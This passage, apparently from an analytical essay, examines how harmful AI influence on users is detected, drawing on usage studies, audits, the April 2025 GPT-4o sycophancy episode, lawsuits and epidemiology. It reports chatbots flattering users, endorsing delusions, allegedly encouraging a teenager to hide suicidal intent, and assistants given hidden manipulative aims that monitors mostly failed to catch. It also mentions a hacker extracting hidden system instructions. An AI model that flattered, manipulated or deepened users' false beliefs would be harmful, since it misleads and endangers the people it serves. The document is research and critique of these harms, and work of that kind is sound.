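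Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level.

The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture, and under 1% on software, which made up around 40% of all use. Personal topics are common on ChatGPT too. In *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, Faisal (2026) summarises a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of conversations sought life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal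 problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the relationship advice can inflame emotions.

In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude seldom made things up. More often it endorsed what the user already thought, or made far too precise claims about something nobody could know, typically what another person was thinking or feeling. Users mostly asked for this agreement and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. The threshold models assume this feedback loop, although a transcript can't show how much the distortion would have grown without the assistant.

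A smaller number of conversations showed signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's advice or sent a message it had drafted, and often regretted it; a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

These rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But on a four-level scale, answering "mild" every time would come within one level of every rating except "severe". The check shows that Opus's ratings broadly matched the person's, but it can't confirm a rate as low as 0.076%. If Opus wrongly rated one in every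 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the reported cases would be mistakes, and a sample of 50 would almost certainly not reveal the problem. The classifier also made errors in the other direction. In a separate test, the first screening step missed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

### What a single transcript leaves out

The bigger problem for detecting slow influence is that the study looked at each conversation in isolation, because privacy restrictions prevented the researchers from following users across conversations.

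In the case of the newsreader who gradually turns against trade unions, every answer is accurate and only slightly slanted, so Opus would probably rate each morning's conversation as "none", or at worst "mild". After two hundred such conversations, the record would show little or no distortion. The instructions for rating distorted beliefs also tell the classifier to look for patterns within a conversation. One questionable statement in more than 20 messages generally doesn't count as a pattern, unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are high. This rule is sensible for finding serious cases, but it filters out the slight, steady influence that would make up belief drift.

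Gradual dependence is hard to see for the same reason. The study found some extreme reliance, including people who asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. But someone who opens forty separate chats a day, each with one reasonable question, would look like forty people who don't depend on the AI. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so a student who can no longer do maths without help might not qualify.

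Harm may also leave no trace in the chat. The classifiers found no case in the December sample where a user's value judgements had clearly been distorted, but the researchers caution that this doesn't mean there were none. People may regret following the AI's advice without returning to the chat to say so, and some never realise that anything went wrong. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. The method therefore finds actual harm most easily when users describe it themselves, so discovery again depends on the first two of the four steps.

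Complete chat histories would show much more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, or in which someone declared romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, or these topics may keep people talking. But these people came forward because they had noticed the harm, so their logs provide little evidence about people who hadn't.

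### Why the rise in 2025 is hard to explain

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

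Sharma and colleagues say the data can't support attributing the increase to the new models. The increase took several months, whereas a change in the model's behaviour should have had most of its effect as soon as people switched. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, and the people who rate conversations may have changed.

Better models could even have caused the increase without behaving any worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month and the classifier flags 20 of them. If a new model writes better code and eliminates 300 of the unflagged conversations, all complaints about broken code, the flagged share rises from 2% to 2.9%, although the number of flagged conversations is still 20.

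A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. The records don't show whether the rest came from a change in Claude or in its users.

### Users liked the flagged conversations

For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users had either acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgements, and showed signs of harm, probably because many of these users said they regretted it.

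This is a problem for the case for wide release, because a company that looked for trouble among its lowest-rated conversations would tend to miss it. The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because each one covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who asked for a text message to an ex-boyfriend might give it a thumbs-up because it was well written.

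The ratings would do more damage if developers trained models to maximize them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will favour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring replies. These were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. Training with this preference model probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it either.

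### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the rates of the most worrying conversations on ChatGPT. The table shows these estimates, and its third column applies them to the 800 million weekly users that Altman reported earlier that month.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
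|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI stresses that such rare events are hard to measure and that it has to accept some false alarms from its detectors to catch enough real cases. Even the clinicians who judged the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

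OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because OpenAI counts people and Anthropic counts conversations. If someone has 30 conversations in a week and shows signs of attachment in one of them, that person counts toward OpenAI's figure, but only one of the 30 conversations counts toward a figure like Anthropic's.

A weekly snapshot also can't show whether anyone is becoming more dependent. The 1.2 million attached users could be the same people every week for a year, which would be good evidence of lasting dependence, or a different group each week who soon recover. The figure would be 0.15% in either case. OpenAI could find out which is true by following accounts over time, but it hasn't published such an analysis with these figures. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since people in crisis may turn to it for help.

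*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, came closer to linking conversation records with people's lives. Besides the 28-day trial, it included an automated search of more than three million conversations for emotional content and a survey of more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. The survey helps because people can report things they would never type into a chat. But dependence could lead to heavy use as easily as heavy use could lead to dependence.

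OpenAI has since begun to connect separate conversations for safety. Its post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult later. In OpenAI's tests with risks spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases where someone might harm others. The post gives no new figures for how common such cases are.

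OpenAI's notes on users' chats can help it notice a risk that isn't visible in any single conversation. But the notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. To track belief drift this way, it would have to keep a long-term file on each user's opinions, which many people would find more disturbing than the drift.

### Would a monitor recognise influence?

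Even with complete histories, a person or a program has to recognise influence in the text. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated monitors can do this. Their experiment builds on PUPPET, their classification of the ways chatbots can manipulate people emotionally.

In one experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and afterwards, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. For some people, the assistant had a hidden harmful aim, such as getting them to spend more or rely on it more. For others, it had a hidden benevolent aim or no hidden aim.

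Assistants with a harmful aim shifted people's beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, whether or not the assistants knew anything about the person. Assistants with a benevolent aim had no clear effect, perhaps because people already agreed with their sensible advice.

The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on every conversation, and calculated the correlation between each score and how far people's beliefs had moved. A correlation is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall perfectly together. A general rating of how persuasive the AI was had the highest correlation, at 0.137. The other eight scores had correlations between −0.049 and 0.039, so they were practically useless for estimating belief change. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the number of manipulative cues was also a poor predictor of how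 many people changed their minds.

These correlations are low partly because people are unpredictable. Ratings varied about as much among people whose assistant had no hidden aim, so most of the change in any one person had some other cause. The published averages imply that even a perfect list of who received the harmful version would correlate at only about 0.2 with movement in the intended direction. A detector could therefore be quite good at spotting manipulation but poor at predicting who changed their mind. The best existing score had a correlation of 0.095 with movement in a particular direction.

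Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict each person's final rating. Predicted and actual change correlated at 0.38 to 0.46 across the four models tested, and adding the person's age, job and personality made little difference. But Shen and colleagues also gave the models each person's first rating, which helps predict the change by itself. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time for no particular reason. Some of the models' success may have come from these patterns rather than from recognising influence in the conversation.

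A company could average such predictions over millions of conversations, which would cancel out most of the random errors but not a consistent bias. In the experiment, beliefs moved by 3.3 points on average, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1. According to the paper's abstract, models underestimate the change, but in its results Llama and Google's Gemini overestimated it. These errors of one to three points are much larger than the 0.3 points a week that could explain the newsreader's drift. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate.

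Using the same monitor to compare two versions of an assistant would be more promising, because a constant bias would affect both equally. Differences in style could still skew the comparison. If one version sounds more enthusiastic, the monitor might predict a larger effect on users even where there is none.

### Testing the model instead of its users

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by talking to the model themselves. They decide what the "user" says, so they can ask two models the same questions and compare the replies.

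*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Princeton University, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 14 opening messages about conspiracies, strange experiences and pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user willing to be led into delusional thinking. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and two research assistants scored every reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery or endorsing a delusion, and for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

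The researchers ran every conversation both on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send messages to a model. Most researchers test models through an API because it is quick and cheap. OpenAI offers versions of its models through the API that are meant to match those in ChatGPT.

| Model and route | Bad behaviour per turn | Good behaviour per turn |
|---|---|---|
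| GPT-4o, API | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, API | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The scores weight each instance by its strength, from 1 to 3. GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, although it still flattered the user in most of its replies. An auditor who tested the models only through the API would have thought GPT-4o much worse than it was for ordinary users, and GPT-5 slightly better. The website may add instructions, filters or other safeguards that API users don't get.

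On the website, the two models suggested getting help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation continued. A five-turn test would therefore have favoured GPT-4o without showing its later decline.

The team ran these API tests in early October 2025 and compared them with a mid-August run from SpiralBench, a public benchmark created by Sam Paech, one of the audit's co-authors. On the same 14 opening messages, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August and about ten times as much good as bad in October, even though the model's name in the API hadn't changed.

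GPT-4o's scores were about the same in both months, so a difference in how the two tests worked probably doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain because it is based on 14 conversations at each date and on scores from GPT-5 itself. By the human graders' scores, the October ratio was only about 2.6 to 1.

The reversal may also have been a deliberate improvement. OpenAI designed this API name to point to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI says it updated GPT-5 to handle distressed users better, and one of its charts refers to a version dated 3 October, which the October audit may have reached. On OpenAI's own test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. But an outsider who relied on the August results in October would have expected the opposite of what the model did, and the API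 name would not have revealed an unannounced change for the worse either.

Kirgis and colleagues tested for conspicuous behaviour over 20 turns, so their audit would miss a slight slant in ordinary answers. An auditor could find one by asking a model the same question about a strike in a thousand different wordings and measuring the average lean, which no reader would notice in a single reply. Shu and colleagues did something similar when they found a liberal framing in GPT-4o's summaries of many historical events. Repeated testing of this kind is probably the best available way to detect subtle steering, because it doesn't depend on users noticing anything. But like any test of the model alone, it can't show whether the answers change anyone's mind.

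### Which version was responsible?

Suppose the newsreader used ChatGPT every morning from August 2025 to August 2026, and a study somehow established that ChatGPT caused the two-point drift. It would still be hard to tell which model was responsible. The newsreader would have started with the August version of GPT-5, received the updated one in October, and had GPT-5.5 Instant by May, when OpenAI described it as the default. All of the drift might have happened in the first two months, or each version might have contributed a little. The version responsible might no longer exist by the time anyone measured the drift.

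The model named on the screen may not be the one replying, because OpenAI says it reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Claude conversations were also spread over eight models in the week that Sharma and colleagues studied, with about 62% using Sonnet 4.5, 22% using Haiku 4.5, 13% using Opus 4.5 and the rest using five older models. Many people also use assistants from more than one company.

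Memory also makes audits harder, because an assistant that remembers its users gives different answers to different people even when the model is the same. If its memory records that one user distrusts doctors, it may describe a new treatment more cautiously to that person than to a neighbour. An auditor with a new account would see neither answer. The Princeton team used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one test wouldn't affect the next. This was the right choice for a fair comparison, but it meant they couldn't test whether memory makes delusions worse, as they suspect.

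Personalisation can also mislead an auditor, because an assistant that leans towards each user's own politics may look balanced to someone who reveals none. To detect this, the auditor would need to invent many users, each with a believable history built up over weeks, and repeat the work for every new version of the assistant.

A company could try to settle the question by replaying old conversations, giving the newsreader's first question to both the old and the new model and comparing their answers. This works for one reply, but the newsreader's next message depended on the answer they received, and nobody knows what they would have typed after a different one. After a few turns, the replay needs a simulated user, and the result depends on how closely that simulation matches the real person. Over a year, the real and simulated conversations could diverge completely.

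Better records would at least narrow the investigation. A company could store the exact model version, hidden instructions and remembered facts behind every reply, and keep old versions available for auditors to test. An investigator could then establish what the newsreader was exposed to and when, but would still have to show that the newsreader's opinion would have been different without that exposure.

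## Case reports, complaints and lawsuits

Audits and searches of company records find only what someone thought to look for. Users sometimes notice problems that nobody at the company was checking for, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. That episode is the strongest evidence in favour of wide deployment as a way of finding problems.

### The flattery of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes one user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden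 instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Outsiders also looked for the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions and compared them with the corrected ones. Restricted access would have made this much harder.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had missed. The update had done well in automated tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The update had also done well in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest. The users who got the update liked it and, according to four employees who spoke to the Times, were more likely to come back every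 day. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch. They said the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the model. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which probably made the model more agreeable, so the test favoured the trait that had become a problem. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

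OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, as it did here. The A/B test averaged the reactions of people who mostly enjoyed the new version. After the public release, a vocal minority who found it ridiculous posted the evidence.

But the model changed overnight, so those users could remember how it had answered on Wednesday, and thousands of other people were noticing the same thing that weekend. Victims of slow influence don't have these advantages. If OpenAI had added the same amount of flattery in twenty small steps over a year, each version would have seemed much like the one before.

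OpenAI's response to the complaints supports this, because it removed a sudden jump in flattery but not the flattery that was already there. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding, so it made that version the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

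### Reports of delusion

Signs of a more serious problem had reached OpenAI a month earlier. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These people had noticed a change, connected it with the AI and told the company, which are three of the four steps to discovery. But they thought something wonderful had happened to them and weren't complaining.

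OpenAI couldn't tell how common such conversations were, because its investigators were looking for problems like fraud and foreign influence operations, and nobody was yet searching chats for psychological distress. Journalists began to uncover cases themselves. Hill's article about users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. By November, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

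In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusions. This safer default model came about five months after the strange emails, compared with four days for the April update. The Times's 50 cases were a tiny fraction of the 560,000 users a week who OpenAI estimated in October had possible psychosis or mania, whatever the cause.

Delusions are harder to spot than an update that makes a chatbot flatter its users, because they develop privately and start at different times for different people. Like the user in the Bayesian model of sycophancy, someone who trusts the chatbot has little reason to suspect it. The people around them may notice first, but a wife, for example, sees only her husband's behaviour and may know nothing about his chats.

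Dependence seems easier for people to recognise in themselves. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, and used language models to sort them by theme. About 39% of the posts they sorted concerned problems such as addiction, relapse and attempts to cut down. They argue that forums like these can give early warning of harms that companies have not acknowledged. This is plausible for dependence, but people who join r/ChatbotAddiction already know what their problem is, while someone whose politics had drifted would have no reason to look for a forum about it.

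People who recognise the problem may also not tell anyone who can act on it. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, they allege that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini and had asked it how to stop her "addiction" to talking to AI.

### How the lawsuits try to prove causation

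Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of the lawsuits against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Seven more followed on 6 November. In February 2026 a judge combined twelve cases into one proceeding, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families' progress that day, when it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

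The plaintiffs in the first eight cases all blame GPT-4o for harm in or after April 2025. They argue that OpenAI designed the product to create psychological dependence by remembering intimate details, seeming human, flattering users, always being available and prolonging conversations. They still have to show that these features caused each injury, and their best evidence is the chat logs.

Orlins's campaigning newsletter *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* summarises the Raines' argument. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, after OpenAI in February relaxed its rules on discussing self-harm, and the share of them about self-harm rose tenfold. OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family.

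OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" of it. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that, according to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

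The increase in use fits both accounts, because a boy who was getting worse might have turned to the chatbot more often. The flags suggest that OpenAI could have known he was in danger, which matters for negligence but doesn't show what caused the danger. ChatGPT's messages are better evidence of the cause. If they discouraged a suicidal teenager from confiding in his family, a jury could see how they could have contributed to the danger without needing a randomised trial.

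Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate argues that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. A court has no control group to test this claim and has to judge it from one man's history, including a divorce and a struggle with alcohol. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's lawsuit continue alongside a separate one for his mother's estate. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his.

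The lawsuit that most resembles belief drift concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for things like homework and hiking routes. In January he decided to read Marcus Aurelius, and first asked the chatbot whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months ChatGPT led him from the Stoics to nihilism and reinforced dark ideas about life and death. They say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family conflict.

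He had used ChatGPT in ordinary ways for years, which gives his parents an unusually clear earlier period to compare against. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT introduced the ideas unprompted. Many teenagers discover Nietzsche without a chatbot, but the logs could show who introduced each idea.

The case also shows how hard it can be to identify the model responsible. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than two months before Mathias died. Even if he began with GPT-4o, his later conversations must have been with another model. Yet his lawyers expect the case to join a proceeding that started with complaints about GPT-4o.

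Lawsuits can also produce evidence regardless of the verdict. For the first eight cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company staff and obtain terabytes of records. According to Fortune, the seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. If such warnings exist, outsiders may be able to see them only through these lawsuits.

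### Why mild drift produces no plaintiff

Case reports are good at revealing severe harm to individuals, especially when there is a detailed log and a clear change in the person's life. They are poor evidence of how common the harm is, or of whether AI users suffer it more than other people. At the world's average suicide rate of about nine deaths per 100,000 people a year, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million people even if chatbots had no effect. Some of the people who died would have talked to ChatGPT about how they felt.

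Mild drift doesn't produce case reports. The newsreader who no longer likes trade unions has no injury a court could compensate, and would probably defend the new opinion if anyone questioned it.

Causation would be nearly impossible to prove as well. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an assistant raises the share of adults who are hostile to unions from 50% to 51%, without making anyone friendlier to them. In a country of 50 million adults, that is half a million people. But 25.5 million people would now be hostile, and only one in 51 of them because of the assistant, so any one of them who sued would have about a 2% chance of being right.

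A rare and severe harm can be easier to attribute to a chatbot. If heavy chatbot use tripled someone's yearly risk of a psychotic episode from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, two out of every three episodes among heavy users would be due to the chatbot, and a typical plaintiff would have a good case. Without other evidence, such as a chat log, the chatbot has to more than double the risk before it becomes the more likely explanation for a typical case. Although the assistant in the first example changed far more people, none of them could win a lawsuit.

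Governments can sue without finding such a person. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to build dependence, and they mention damage to critical thinking. Such suits are probably the most promising legal route for diffuse harm. But most of the examples in the complaints involve violence, suicide, delusions or dangerous medical advice, presumably because a judge will find these more convincing than evidence that many people think slightly less carefully.

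### What users missed when it was gone

Withdrawing a model can unintentionally reveal that users depend on it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, some users protested that the new model was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Some of them were clearly emotionally attached to GPT-4o, but until then they would have looked like satisfied customers in OpenAI's usage figures.

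The same thing had happened before on a smaller scale. Replika, an AI companion app, once used OpenAI's technology. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. In 2024, people testing ChatGPT's new voice before its release told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Kirk and colleagues deliberately used a similar loss in their goodbye test.

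Withdrawing a model gives its users a sudden "before and after" that gradual dependence lacks, but it is a crude test. The protests over GPT-4o don't show how many people were attached to it, since those who minded most were the most likely to speak up, and some may simply have preferred its writing. Complaints about losing a friend are stronger evidence of attachment, because people rarely describe ordinary product changes that way.

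The protests also can't show whether these users were worse off for having had GPT-4o. A withdrawal wouldn't expose belief drift either. If the newsreader lost the assistant tomorrow, they would still hold their new opinion of trade unions, at least for a while, and would have nothing to protest about.

OpenAI's response shows that finding dependence doesn't always lead a company to reduce it. In October 2025 Altman said the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT until 29 January 2026, two weeks before removing it.

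### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

In each of these cases, people at least knew they were talking to an AI. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment on people who didn't know. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers with approval from the University of Zurich's ethics committee secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

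Over four months, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For each post, a language model wrote 16 possible replies, and a second model picked the best. In one version, the AI also guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it went up.

The analysis covers the 478 posts that their writers didn't later delete. The personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human comments. A third version, trained to imitate the forum's successful comments, earned one 9% of the time. The human figure includes every direct reply, even careless ones, so it is easy to beat. A delta also records what someone felt that day, and the researchers didn't check whether the change lasted.

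The researchers report that nobody on the forum raised a concern that an AI had written the comments. If the three groups of posts were about equal in size, around 70 people said publicly that one of these comments had changed their mind. Although they had noticed the change and could name the comment responsible, which is far more than the newsreader could do, they didn't connect it with an AI.

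Few places seem better suited to catching this kind of manipulation than the forum, where every comment was public and members pick arguments apart as a hobby. Yet the experiment came to light only because the researchers disclosed it, as they had always planned to, and the anger that followed ended the project. Someone running a covert campaign would not plan to disclose it, and if training had accidentally given a model a slant, there might be nobody who knew about it.

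## Population data and the problem of a cause everyone shares

Population statistics might reveal a change that no user reports. But epidemiologists have long known that such statistics may not show an effect when nearly everyone is exposed to its cause.

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, imagines a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Some people get lung cancer and others don't, but the sick have smoked no more than the healthy. Researchers who compare them find only what makes some smokers more susceptible than others, and conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease. Rose also gives the real example of heart disease in Britain, where towns with softer water had more deaths. This pattern did not appear within Scotland, where everyone's water is soft.

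Suppose nearly every adult used the same AI assistant, and it made them all slightly less supportive of trade unions. A survey might show that support had fallen more among homeowners than among tenants, but it couldn't show that the assistant had caused the fall in both groups.

A cause can also be responsible for most of the harm while explaining little about which individuals are harmed. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual differences in lung cancer deaths, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, so knowing that someone smokes is a poor way to predict whether they will.

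Rose's answer is to compare populations with different exposure, or the same population at different times. Marmot notes the traditional objection, known as the ecological fallacy, that a country with more smokers may have more lung cancer without the smokers being the ones who get it. Comparing countries by AI use has a further problem, because those where people took up assistants early are probably richer and younger than the rest, and may already have been changing in different ways.

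### Why non-users are a poor comparison

Many people still don't use AI, but comparing them with users can understate AI's effect because users influence them. Suppose AI use lowers users' support for unions by 2 points. Non-users work and argue with these people and read articles they wrote with AI help, so non-users' support falls by 1.5 points. A comparison of the two groups would show a difference of only 0.5 points. If 70% of adults use AI, average support has fallen by 1.85 points, almost four times as much.

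The smaller difference would also require a much larger trial. On the newsreader's scale, a simple trial would need about 25,000 people per group to detect it reliably, instead of about 1,600 for the full 2 points. Random assignment doesn't prevent spillover, because people who agree to give up AI for a year still have colleagues who use it. Spillover could also make the effect look too big. If non-users were so irritated by their colleagues' new opinions that they moved half a point towards the unions, the measured difference would be 2.5 points.

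Users and non-users also differ before they try an assistant. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, and this kind of use was associated with lower wellbeing. The lower wellbeing may have come before the chatbot use. Following people for years would help, since researchers could compare each person with their earlier self, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a lack of long-term studies of AI and mental health.

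Many people also use several assistants, and developers keep replacing the models behind them. Suppose ChatGPT moves its users by 2 points, and a researcher compares them with people who don't use it. If half of the second group use a rival that moves them by the same 2 points, the comparison shows an effect of only 1 point, even without any spillover. Rival products quite plausibly lean the same way, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

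### Words that chatbots favour

The clearest sign that chatbots have changed a population is in people's choice of words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more than human writers did. The word soon became more common in scientific papers, but this could mean only that scientists were pasting in text from ChatGPT. Unscripted conversation avoids this problem because speakers can't paste in text.

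In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked at podcasts. The latest version covers episodes up to April 2026. To find words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, they had its models polish thousands of human texts and checked which words became more common. They then transcribed podcasts and used software to select 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted.

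They also had to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, so they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, so if "delve" later became more common than the mix, ChatGPT was a likely reason. The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below this estimate.

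| Type of podcast | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly. Only two clearly became less common. The researchers found no similar rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT was only reflecting a trend that had already begun.

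In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a smaller and less consistent change in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. As a group, the words associated with AI became about 23% more common after 2022, while their synonyms barely changed. But "crucial" and "realm", which chatbots also use often, became significantly less common. They compared only two periods and left open whether AI caused the change.

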